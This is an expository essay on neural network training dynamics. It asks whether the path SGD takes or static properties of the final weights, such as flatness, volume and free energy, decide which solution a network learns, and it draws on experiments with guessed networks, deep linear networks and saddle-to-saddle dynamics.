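# Does a neural network learn only what it can build step by step? Training dynamics as a selection mechanism

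## What does it mean to say that the path decides the endpoint?

Training dynamics are the changes in a neural network's weights from their random starting values to their final ones. Many different sets of final weights can fit the training data equally well, but each run ends at only one. Researchers explain why a run ends where it does in two broad ways. Some look at the final weights and their surroundings, and argue that training favours solutions that are flat, simple, or occupy a large region of weight space. Others look at the path the weights took, and argue that a network mostly learns what it can build in pieces, each of which helps as soon as it appears.

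A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. For any setting of the weights the network turns inputs into outputs, and a loss function scores how bad those outputs are. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape whose floor has as many dimensions as the network has weights. The gradient at a point is the list of slopes there, one for each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient g of the loss on that batch, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

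w_new = w_old − η·g

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, and the endpoint is the final weights together with the function they compute.

A basin is a region of this landscape from which descent leads to the same low-loss area. A barrier is a rise in loss along a particular path between two points, and its height is the highest loss on the path minus the higher of the losses at the two ends. In a space of a million dimensions, a straight line between two solutions may cross a barrier that a curved path avoids. A saddle is a point where the slope is zero in every direction, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, and the loss ½(1 − ab)² has a saddle at a = b = 0. From there, raising both weights together lowers the loss, raising one while lowering the other increases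 it, and changing either weight alone leaves it unchanged.

Many endpoints can fit the same training data. Some of them compute the same function, since swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. The more interesting ones compute different functions. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) discusses a small network that learns to add two numbers modulo 113 from about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The training data leave roughly 8,900 answers open, and any way of filling them in fits the data perfectly. One solution is a lookup table that stores the training pairs and fails on the rest. Another is a trigonometric method that places the numbers on a circle, adds their angles and gets every pair right. The size of the network doesn't determine which kind of solution it learns. Furman also recounts a 2017 experiment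 in which Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on randomly shuffled labels and it memorised them, although the same architecture generalised well when the labels were real.

### Two accounts of one outcome

A static account explains which endpoint training reaches using only facts about the endpoint and its neighbourhood in weight space. These might be how low the loss is, how steeply it rises nearby, or what volume of weights does about equally well. The purest case is a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights obtained by conditioning a prior distribution on the data. The probability it assigns to each setting of the weights doesn't depend on how training would get there. In a comment under his post, Furman points out that what SGD learns early shapes what it learns later, and that this doesn't happen in Bayesian learning.

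On a kinetic account, the chance of reaching an endpoint also depends on the paths that lead to it from the starting weights. Two solutions might have the same loss and low-loss regions of the same size around them, yet training might reach one far more often because a downhill path leads to it, while a long flat stretch lies before the other. Since every endpoint is reached by some path, the kinetic claim has content only because it implies that changing the path changes the result even when the possible endpoints stay the same.

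Chemists have long made a distinction of this kind for reactions in which the same ingredients can form either of two products. IUPAC's *kinetic control* (2025), an entry in the international chemistry union's compendium of terms, describes the case where the relative rates of the forward reactions determine the proportions of the products. Under what IUPAC calls *thermodynamic control*, the equilibrium constant for converting one product into the other determines them. At room temperature, cyclopentadiene and furan mainly give the product that forms faster, which is the less stable of the two. At 81 °C, given long enough, the more stable product takes over, because the faster-forming product keeps breaking down into the ingredients, which can then react again.

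Suppose a starting material turns into products A and B at rates k_A and k_B, while A turns into B at rate r_AB and B turns into A at rate r_BA. Early on, the ratio of A to B is k_A/k_B. After a long time it is r_BA/r_AB, which doesn't depend on k_A or k_B. For a neural network, training runs with different random seeds correspond to the molecules, and the solutions they reach correspond to the products. The kinetic account is right to the extent that runs stop while the mix of solutions still reflects how quickly runs first reach each one. A static account can be right if runs move between solutions freely enough that where they end up doesn't depend on which solution they reached first.

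Noise in SGD plays the role of heat. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, and the resulting jitter can carry the weights over a barrier. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, treats training as a problem of escape from basins, with a waiting time that depends on the height of the barrier. The lower the effective temperature, the longer the weights stay in one basin. The noise is also stronger in some directions than in others, so the weights leave a sharp minimum much sooner than a wide valley of the same depth. One theoretical result in the review replaces the height of the barrier with its logarithmic height, roughly the logarithm of the ratio between the loss at the top and the loss at the bottom. If that is right, a basin whose lowest loss is very near zero is exceptionally hard to leave, and large networks often reach such basins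 because they fit their training data almost perfectly.

In physics, the counterpart of the most stable product is the state with the lowest free energy. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) describes SGD at a given learning rate as settling into a state that minimises free energy, not the loss alone. Free energy is the average loss minus temperature times entropy, where entropy measures how much room there is at that level of loss, so a broad region can have lower free energy than a slightly deeper but narrow one. This account is static in the sense used here, since it concerns the state after the run has settled. Real training runs may not get that far. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which amounts to cooling the mixture, and cooling can freeze in whatever has formed by then.

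### Twenty settings at once, or ten and then ten

Simple counting gives a reason to expect the route to matter so much. If a device has 20 two-way switches and is useful only when all 20 are right, someone who sets them at random, with no hint from failed attempts, needs about 2^20 = 1,048,576 tries. If the switches instead form two blocks of ten, and getting either block right brings a visible improvement by itself, the searcher finds one block in about 2^10 = 1,024 tries, leaves it alone, and finds the other in about 1,024 more. The total is about 2,048 tries, some 500 times fewer, though the solution still requires all 20 switches to be right.

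Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery set out this argument in 2023 under the name "low-hanging fruit prior", a prior being a tendency to favour some solutions over others before seeing any data. Their version adds a rival solution that needs only 15 settings but cannot be found in parts. The rival should win by the usual measure of simplicity, because a random setting of the switches hits it 32 times as often as the 20-setting solution. But a blind search for it takes about 2^15 = 32,768 tries, 16 times as many as the two blocks need. If both searches run side by side, one try each per round, the longer solution arrives first about 94% of the time. So a static account, which counts settings, and a kinetic account, which counts tries, rank the two solutions in opposite order. The number of tries in a staged search depends mainly on the size of the largest block that must be found in one go,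 and hardly on the total length of the solution.

Gradient descent follows slopes rather than guessing blindly, so these figures are not estimates of training time. A failed guess gives the searcher no information, whereas a few passes through the network give a slope for every weight at once. If each of 20 weights has a clear slope of its own, SGD adjusts all of them together and needs far fewer than 2,048 steps. The arithmetic of guessing applies only where the loss is nearly flat until most of the settings are right, because the slopes there carry almost no information about which way to go. Vaintrob and Panickssery warned that the difficulty of learning a single indivisible part depends on the shape of the surrounding basin as well as the number of weights involved. Only the example's contrast between partial credit and no partial credit carries over to networks.

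Gradient descent is also more demanding than the searcher with the switches in one respect. The searcher flips ten switches at once and keeps the result if it helps. SGD moves in tiny steps, so a block has to start reducing the loss while it is still barely formed. In the two-weight example above, ab = 1 removes the whole loss, but at a = b = 0 the slope is zero and descent can't start. At a = b = 0.1 the slope is about 0.1 in each weight, which is enough for descent to begin. Whether a part reduces the loss by itself can therefore depend on where the weights start.

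### What counts as a useful step

In the kinetic account, a useful step is a change to the network that lowers the expected loss by itself, before any later changes. "Expected" means averaged over all the data the network could be trained on, not just the few examples in the current batch. If training adds a penalty on large weights, as it often does, the loss includes that penalty. In the modular-addition network, the data alone give no reason to stop using the lookup table, and Furman credits such a penalty with the later move to the trigonometric method.

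The definition applies to a short stretch of training and not to each update. For a small learning rate, the average change in the expected loss L from one step of SGD is approximately

−η‖∇L‖² + ½η²·E[gᵀHg]

where ∇L is the true gradient, g is the gradient on a random batch, H is the matrix of curvatures of the loss and E is the average over batches. The first term always lowers the loss. In a valley the second one raises it, because noisy steps overshoot the bottom. A single update may go uphill simply because its batch was unrepresentative, and so a string of updates can contain many small rises and still amount to a useful step. Near the floor of a valley the two terms can cancel, so long as different batches still pull in different directions. This is the familiar observation, which *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* sets out to explain, that SGD at a fixed learning rate often brings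 the loss down to a certain level and no further.

The definition excludes a change that raises the expected loss now and lowers it only once something else is in place. SGD can still make such a change through noise, but the gradient does not favour it. Usefulness also depends on what the network already contains. A part that does nothing at the start may become useful after another has formed, so the order of learning matters.

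### Who has argued for studying the route

Naomi Saphra made an early case for studying training in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She compared interpretability researchers who try to work out what a network computes from the finished model alone to biologists who ignore evolution. In her best example, she and her coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, and the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that the runs had become trapped in separate basins, but the finished models would have looked the same if some runs were merely slower and one cluster was an earlier stage of the other. So the team went back to checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued, while some other models crossed to the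 better cluster. Some runs were therefore trapped, but not all, which the team could not have established from the final weights alone.

Saphra acknowledged limits to what training history can explain. She wrote that causal claims need interventions, and that some claims about a model can be made without observing its training at all. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she said that little things early in training can steer a model in ways it cannot recover from, but that some things one expects to matter a lot turn out not to.

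She also co-wrote a broader manifesto, *Position*, in which Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe models as snapshots of processes that unfold in time. They want a science that can predict the outcome of a training run, then intervene in a run that is going wrong, and finally design runs that produce chosen properties. They cite evidence that partly trained checkpoints of a model were better than smaller, fully trained models for forecasting which text it would memorise. That is a good reason to save checkpoints, but it is weaker support for the kinetic account than it may seem, because a checkpoint would help to forecast the endpoint even if every training path led to the same one. Biderman and colleagues answer sceptics who think networks too complicated for theory by pointing to partial regularities that already yield predictions, above all the scaling laws that forecast a model's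 loss from its size and computing budget. They regard the field as far from a scientific theory, whereas Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that one is already emerging.

Furman's proposal is the closest to the kinetic account. He splits the loss into two parts, a map from weights to the function that the network computes and a measure of how far that function is from the target. The measure is simple and usually convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys. With squared error, if the network's outputs could move in a straight line from their starting values to the correct ones, the loss would fall all the way, reaching a quarter of its initial value at the halfway point. But small changes to the weights cannot produce every small change to the function, so he suggests that learnability depends on which paths through the space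 of functions the map provides. If simple programs lie on the way to more complicated ones, gradient descent can build the complicated ones incrementally, where a search through all programs would be hopeless.

Furman calls this "speculative and imprecise", and he has not yet defined what would make two programs adjacent. He also does not offer it as a replacement for static explanations. In the comments on the post, he agrees completely that the map from weights to functions is strongly biased towards simple functions, and one can describe that bias without mentioning any path.

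## How much can be predicted from the endpoint alone?

If nearly all the weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, SGD can generalise just by finding a setting that fits, as long as it doesn't favour the bad ones. The order in which it learns things then hardly matters. Static accounts develop different versions of this idea, but most claim that good solutions sit in larger regions of weight space than bad ones.

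### Flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest curvature at the minimum. Flat minima might generalise better because the minimum for new data is in a slightly different place from the minimum for the training data. This small shift raises the loss of the trained weights only slightly if the minimum is flat, but may raise it a lot if the minimum is sharp. A flat minimum is also simpler in the sense that its weights need less precision and so take fewer digits to describe.

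But curvature depends on how a network represents a function, as well as on the function itself. In the two-weight network with loss ½(1 − ab)², every point with ab = 1 makes the same predictions, and the largest curvature there is a² + b². This is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, so the same function is about fifty times sharper at the second point. The same thing happens in ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten changes the curvature but not the function. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* presents local entropy as the way to avoid this problem. Local entropy measures how much low-loss weight space surrounds a solution, while sharpness measures only the curvature at one point.

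### Counting the solutions that generalise

The volume hypothesis is that, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more volume in weight space than those that generalise badly. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as an alternative to the common view that SGD itself is biased towards good solutions.

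A short calculation gives a reason to believe it. Suppose random weights compute the correct function with probability p. Those weights fit any number of training examples. A function that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most 0.95^n, so on average the bad functions that fit the data take up at most that share of weight space. Even if p is as small as 2^−1000, about 13,500 examples reduce the bad share to the same size, and by 14,000 the good solutions outweigh the bad by more than ten billion to one. The number of examples needed grows with log(1/p), and the number of weights matters only through its effect on p. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, find reasoning of this kind in two theoretical papers from 2024, and describe random search as a choice from a list of roughly 1/p hypotheses.

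The argument works only if simple functions have a reasonably large p. They should, because a function that requires only a few neurons leaves the rest of a large network fairly free, so many weight settings compute it. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a theorem based on this idea for deep ReLU networks. They assume that a small network, w neurons wide and d layers deep, explains the data, and they draw the weights of a larger network, W wide and D deep, uniformly from all the settings that fit. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the random network's error is at most about wdWD/n. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, whereas the large network has about 9 million weights. The result still holds if an adversary corrupts some training labels, but the bound gets worse as more labels are corrupted.

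### The free energy formula

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a finer measure of volume. A model is singular if changing its weights in some direction leaves the function it computes unchanged, as in most neural networks. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, says that generalisation depends on how quickly the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the maximum allowed loss falls, and not just on how broad the basins are.

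Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With a single weight w and loss w², the weights with loss below ε lie within ε^½ of zero, so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴ they lie within ε^¼, so λ is 1/4. At ε = 10^−8 the second region is a hundred times wider than the first. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and singular models have that value or less. The two-weight network has λ = 1/2 rather than 1 at every point where ab = 1, because moving along that curve doesn't change the loss. Rescaling therefore changes the sharpness of a solution but not its λ.

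The posterior probability of a region of weight space is proportional to e^−F, where the region's free energy F is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example at the best point in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The region with the lowest F is the most probable. If the loss is the negative log-probability that the network gives to the correct answers, the best weights give the whole dataset a probability of e^−nL, which accounts for the first term. Weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the best are almost as good, because their total loss over n examples is at most about 1 higher. These weights fill a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ. Multiplying e^−nL by n^−λ and taking the negative logarithm gives the formula, apart from terms that grow more slowly than log n.

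The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only with its logarithm, so more data can reverse the ranking of two solutions. Suppose that solution B has a loss lower than A's by 0.0001 per example, but a λ higher by 10. B has the lower free energy when

0.0001·n > 10·log n

At 100,000 examples, B's lower loss reduces its F by 10 relative to A's, but its higher λ adds 115, so the posterior favours A by a factor of more than 10^45. The two effects cancel at about 1.4 million examples. At 2 million, the reduction is 200 and the increase is 145, so the posterior favours B by a factor of more than 10^23. The neglected terms could move the switching point somewhat, by about 100,000 examples if they left a difference of 10 in F.

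This prediction follows from facts about endpoints and is surprisingly precise. But it applies to the posterior, and a run of SGD that settled at A early could stay there long after the posterior had moved to B.

### Does SGD find what the posterior favours?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the most direct comparison between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images, and stopped each run once the network classified all of them correctly. They then recorded the network's answers on 100 test images and counted each of the about 1.3 × 10^30 possible patterns of answers as a separate function. In a million SGD runs and a million draws from an estimate of the posterior, the same few tens of patterns made up 90% of the probability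 in both samples. The two probabilities of a given pattern typically agreed to within a factor of ten. SGD got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the posterior 1.61%.

The correlation also appeared with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, with a recurrent network on film reviews, and with several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the bias towards simple functions exists before training begins, and that SGD adds smaller differences that depend on choices such as batch size.

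The agreement is impressive, but the experiment's design limits what we can conclude from it. Mingard and colleagues couldn't sample the posterior of the real network, so they used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact only when the layers are infinitely wide. And when both methods get over 98% of the images right, they must agree on most of them. The team also found that they could estimate the probability of a whole pattern of errors quite accurately by multiplying each image's chance of error. The match over 10^30 possible functions may therefore come largely from agreement about which of 100 images are hard, and quite different learning procedures could agree about that too.

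### Networks found by guessing

Chiang and colleagues fitted networks without gradients, using a procedure called Guess and Check. It draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies all the training examples correctly, and otherwise draws again. They applied it to LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, on two-class problems from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 2 to 32 training examples. When guessed and SGD-trained networks had similar losses, after a rescaling meant to make the losses comparable, they did about equally well on new images. Chiang and colleagues also showed that bad solutions exist by deliberately training small networks to fit 11 examples while failing on five test examples, but ordinary SGD showed no sign of ending in such solutions.

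The main challenge came from Peleg and Hein (2024), who, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the match to starting weights that held SGD back. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from the same wide range of weights that they used for guessing. Weights that large make the network's outputs very confident, so once it classifies every training example correctly, the loss is tiny, the gradients almost vanish, and SGD effectively stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks per method, trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the wide range of starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing did not improve, because in these networks multiplying all the weights of a layer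 by the same positive number never changes the class the network picks.

Peleg and Hein also disputed the rescaled loss that Chiang and colleagues had used to argue that wider networks have a larger volume of good solutions. When they rescaled the loss by an estimate of how strongly the network's output responds to its input, the trend reversed, and wider guessed networks did worse at a fixed loss. They therefore based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no rescaling. Widening the network improved the test accuracy of SGD but barely changed that of guessing or the chance that a random guess fits the data, so they credit SGD with the benefit of width. Adding layers made guessing worse and SGD either worse or no better. They attribute this to the architecture, at least when there are so few training examples.

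In another experiment, Peleg and Hein used SGD to further train guessed networks that already classified the training images perfectly. Test accuracy improved in almost every case. The solutions SGD reaches must therefore fill only a small part of the volume that fits these few examples, and volume alone can't account for the 96.3%.

This result supports the kinetic account less than it may seem to. The networks that started from a guessed solution ended up with similar accuracy and margins to those that started from scratch, where the margin measures how far inputs lie from the boundary between the classes. SGD seems to be biased here towards solutions with wide margins, and a wide margin is a property of the endpoint. Peleg and Hein's evidence counts against volume as the static property that matters, but it doesn't show that the route matters.

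### Measuring volume without guessing

Guessing is practical only with a few dozen examples, but physicists have ways of estimating volumes that are far too small to hit by chance. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the loss as their energy. They used Wang–Landau sampling, which explores the system's states while steering away from those it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed to visit every kind of state equally often gives the entropy of each kind, which is the logarithm of its volume. They mapped entropy against both training loss and test performance, so they could see how well the typical network at a given training loss does on new data.

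At low training loss, the typical network beat the average SGD-trained network at classifying points on two spirals, predicting house prices, and recognising digits from 250 training images. It did slightly better or about equally well at predicting an electronic property of polymers from text strings that encode their structure. The networks in these main tests had between 116 and about 38,500 adjustable weights.

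Yang and colleagues widened a network on a spiral regression task from 30 neurons per layer to 1,000, or just over a million weights. The typical network's lead over trained networks shrank as the width grew and was gone at the largest size. (The comparison here was with Adam, a variant of SGD, because plain SGD did much worse.) Typical solutions still generalised about as well as trained ones at that size, which is good evidence that volume favours generalisation. But the same measurements are hard to reconcile with the idea that SGD picks solutions in proportion to their volume. If it did, it would generalise as well as the typical network, and in the narrow networks it did worse.

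Peleg and Hein had found that SGD did much better than random sampling, while Yang and colleagues found that it did worse. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They ran a parallel version of Wang–Landau sampling on networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, using training sets of 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes. Across three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

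That partly reconciles the results. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, since Yang and colleagues' spiral classification task had only 40 training points, not many more than Peleg and Hein's maximum of 32. Recognising a digit presumably takes more examples to learn than a pattern in two dimensions. The calculation with 0.95^n also predicts that the lead shrinks with more data, whatever SGD does. Enough data removes the bad solutions from the volume, so random sampling rarely draws one. SGD and random sampling can therefore both reach the right answer without choosing among solutions in the same way.

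There may be no general rule about architecture either. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network whose weights form a chain of matrices multiplied together, guessing generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as the chain gets longer. In Peleg and Hein's image networks, width had almost no effect on how well guessing generalised, and greater depth made it worse.

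### Could SGD be sampling by volume?

Two papers from 2017 set out conditions under which SGD would behave like a Bayesian sampler. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* treats SGD at a constant learning rate as a process that moves to an optimum and then bounces around near it. With suitable settings, the distribution of weights it visits there approximates the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* compares SGD with Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise that samples the posterior if it runs for long enough. The two would match if the gradient noise had the right strength and that strength were the same in all directions and everywhere in weight space. The chance of finding the weights near a particular minimum would then be proportional to that minimum's Bayesian evidence, which corresponds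 to e^−F. Real gradient noise is uneven and changes with the weights, so *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* cautions that SGD need not have an equilibrium of this kind.

*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* tests a looser version, in which the free energy is average loss minus temperature times entropy, or U − TS. This is a different quantity from Watanabe's nL + λ log n. Both weigh loss against how much room the parameters have, but the relative weight depends on the amount of data in Watanabe's formula and on the learning rate here.

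Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at various fixed learning rates, and estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 positions of the weights along each run. For each learning rate, they looked for a temperature at which that run's loss and entropy gave a lower free energy than those of a run at any other learning rate. Since they chose the temperature to fit, the test was whether such a temperature existed and rose steadily with the learning rate. It did so over a broad range of learning rates for a network too small to fit all its training data, but only at moderate learning rates for a network large enough to fit everything. At low learning rates, the larger network's temperature fell towards zero and SGD kept reducing the loss.

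They attribute the difference to gradient noise. If a network fits every example exactly, the gradient on each example vanishes, so gradients no longer differ between batches. The volume hypothesis is about exactly such networks, and at a low learning rate they settle in one solution instead of exploring others. Even at the rates where the free-energy description works, Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured entropy along individual runs. This measurement shows how much room a run has in the region it reached, but little about how different runs are distributed among distant regions.

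The larger obstacle is how long the search would take. When random weights compute the correct function with probability 2^−1000, around 14,000 examples are enough for solutions that generalise to make up most of the volume that fits the data, but finding one by guessing could take about 10^301 tries. Madhow and Wang accept that the random learner in their theorem is infeasible to run. On small tasks, the guessing and entropy experiments are good evidence that most of the volume that fits the data also generalises, provided there is enough data for the task. They can't show that volume determines which solutions SGD finds on a task where guessing would never succeed, because there are no guessed networks to compare with SGD's solutions. Wang–Landau sampling can find rarer solutions than guessing can, but it also moves through weight space in steps, and it could take impractically long to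 find a region if nothing nearby guides it there. SGD reaches such a region only if there is a slope to follow, and the region's size doesn't guarantee one.

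## How does gradient descent build a solution in stages?

A slope can point the right way and still be so slight that following it achieves almost nothing for a long time. In the two-weight network with loss ½(1 − ab)², this happens near a = b = 0, and it gets much worse when more weights have to grow together. Suppose that k weights should have a product of 1:

L = ½(1 − a₁a₂…a_k)²

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived a loss of this form for networks with many layers. A signal passes through each layer in turn, so its overall strength is a product with one factor per layer.

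Start every weight at 0.01, and let the weights follow the exact gradient in steps so small that they move continuously. This idealised version of SGD, known as gradient flow, has no noise, and one unit of its time corresponds to 1/η ordinary steps. The downhill slope for each weight is the remaining error (1 minus the product) times the product of the other weights. Weights that start equal therefore stay equal, and each one obeys

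da/dt = (1 − a^k)·a^(k−1)

The time needed to grow from a₀ to a is the integral of 1/[(1 − a^k)·a^(k−1)] between those values. While a is small, 1 − a^k is close to 1, so the integral is roughly ln(a/a₀) for k = 2 and ½(1/a₀² − 1/a²) for k = 4. With four weights, growing from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about ½(10,000 − 4) = 4,998 units.

| Weights that must grow together | Slope at 0.01 | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.1 to 0.5 |
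|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 98 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 4,998 | 48 |

With four weights, about 4,950 of the 4,998 units of time pass before the weights reach 0.1, and by then the loss has fallen by only 0.02%. The steps in this period are technically useful, since the loss falls throughout. But at the start it falls by about 4 × 10^−12 per unit of time, compared with 0.98 for a single weight. In a real run, the noise from one batch to the next could easily swamp a slope of one in a million for each weight.

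If the same four weights are split into two pairs, each with its own target, the loss becomes ½(1 − a₁a₂)² + ½(1 − a₃a₄)². All four weights then reach 0.5 after 4.1 units, about 1,200 times sooner than before the split. This matches the earlier contrast between twenty switches and two blocks of ten, but here the learner uses gradient descent. When parts reduce the loss only in combination, learning starts slowly, and the delay grows steeply with the number of parts.

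### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network is a chain of layers that only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. With two layers it computes y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the extra layer changes how the network learns because the loss now depends on the product of two learned matrices.

Saxe and colleagues divided the learning task into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with the pattern in the outputs that goes with it, and its strength s measures how strongly the data link the two. (Mathematically, the strengths are the singular values of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs.) If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the modes, the modes don't interact. Each has its own pair of factors, a and b, and its own loss ½(s − ab)². If the factors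 start equal, their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

At first u grows exponentially at rate 2s, and then it levels off at s. The time it takes to get from a small starting value u₀ to half its final value is

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s)

Doubling a mode's strength roughly halves the time it takes to learn, whereas the starting value affects that time only logarithmically. Take three modes with strengths 4, 2 and 1, all starting at u₀ = 0.0001. They are half learned at times 1.3, 2.5 and 4.6, and the loss falls in steps from 10.5 to about 2.5, then about 0.5, then zero. If they start at 10^−8 instead, the times become 2.5, 4.8 and 9.2. Each mode's rise still takes as long as before, so the extra time lengthens the flat stretches of the loss curve and makes the steps more distinct.

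In practice nobody aligns the starting weights with the modes, so Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on networks that started from small random weights. They generated the data from a branching tree, with 1,000 features for each of 32 items. The linear networks followed the predicted curves closely. So did networks of tanh neurons, whose output flattens out for large inputs, though Saxe and colleagues thought the tanh networks' match probably depended on the task.

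They also found that depth need not cause long delays. They trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on handwritten digits, tuning the learning rate for each depth. At every depth, the product of the factors for each mode started at 0.001. The number of steps needed levelled off as they added layers. Keeping the starting product fixed means that deeper networks start with larger individual factors, about 0.93 each in a chain of 99 equal factors.

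### When the order of learning decides the endpoint

A network can learn in stages without the order of those stages affecting its final solution. If only one matrix fits the data, a deep linear network trained for long enough learns every mode and ends with the same function whatever the order. But if many functions fit, the network may match the training data after learning only a few modes. The loss is then zero, so the remaining modes never grow.

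Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) studied this in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, using a model that multiplies each input by a non-negative number σ and adds up the results. They wrote each σ as w^N, where N represents depth. This doesn't change the set of functions the model can express. Each w follows the same equation as in the product example, apart from a constant factor and a general target in place of 1. With N = 1, all the σ values approach their targets at the same rate, and when many solutions fit, training reaches one that usually spreads its weight over many inputs. With N of 2 or more and small starting weights, the largest σ values grow first, which favours solutions that use few inputs.

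Depth strongly affects how small the starting weights must be for a model to learn in distinct stages. Suppose two target values are 1.1 and 1, and the model should learn 90% of the larger before it has learned 10% of the smaller. Solving Gissin and colleagues' equations shows that w must start below about 6 × 10^−11 at depth two, but only below about 0.045 at depth three. They prove that as the two values get closer, the starting size needed for distinct stages shrinks exponentially at depth two but only polynomially at greater depths. They think this is one reason such stages are hard to see in shallow models.

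Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, give an example with full matrices. They trained a four-layer linear network to complete a 10 × 10 table from some of its entries. The complete table had rank 3, so three modes were enough to describe it, but infinitely many tables of higher rank also fit the visible entries. When training started from small weights, the loss fell in steps, with plateaus where the network used zero, one and two modes, before the network settled on three.

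A static account could also predict a preference for low rank here, because a low-rank table leaves more of the network's weights free. So the results so far show how a network comes to prefer simple solutions, but they don't show that the route training takes and the size of a region ever favor different solutions.

### From saddle to saddle

The plateaus in these examples occur near saddles. Jacot and colleagues conjectured that a linear network with very small starting weights moves from near one saddle to near the next, gaining rank each time. They proved this only for the first move, from the origin, where all weights are zero, to a rank-one saddle. For networks with more than three layers, their proof guarantees even this move only with probability at least one half.

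*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) offers a mechanism that covers many more kinds of network. When a narrow network has reached its best solution, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight is zero. Adding a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero leaves the network's output unchanged. The slopes for the outgoing weights are zero because the neuron's output is zero, and the slopes for the incoming weights are zero because changing them can't affect the network's output while the outgoing weights are zero. Every slope in the wider network is therefore zero too. If using the new neuron can reduce the loss, this point is typically a saddle.

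Paths between such saddles run along invariant manifolds, regions of weight space that gradient flow never leaves once inside. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the network behaves as if it had one fewer neuron. A neuron whose weights are all zero also stays at zero.

A stage begins near a saddle where the network behaves like one with only h units. A unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that an image network slides across a picture) or an attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in a text). Small deviations from the saddle grow at different rates, and the fastest becomes much larger than the others before the loss has changed much. The weights therefore leave the saddle close to a manifold on which the network behaves as if it had h + 1 units. They follow this manifold,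 and the loss drops quickly until it is as low as h + 1 units can make it. That point is the next saddle, where a new plateau begins. If several deviations grow at the same rate, the network can gain several units at once.

Zhang and colleagues show that "simple" means something slightly different in each architecture. Linear networks gain rank, ReLU networks gain kinks in the function they compute, and attention models gain heads. One deviation also outgrows the rest for different reasons. In linear networks, the cause is the data, since weights grow faster along stronger modes. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the operation used in language models, the cause is the starting weights, because heads that begin slightly larger grow disproportionately faster. For example, under the equation dv/dt = v², a value that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when one that started at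 0.009 is still at about 0.08.

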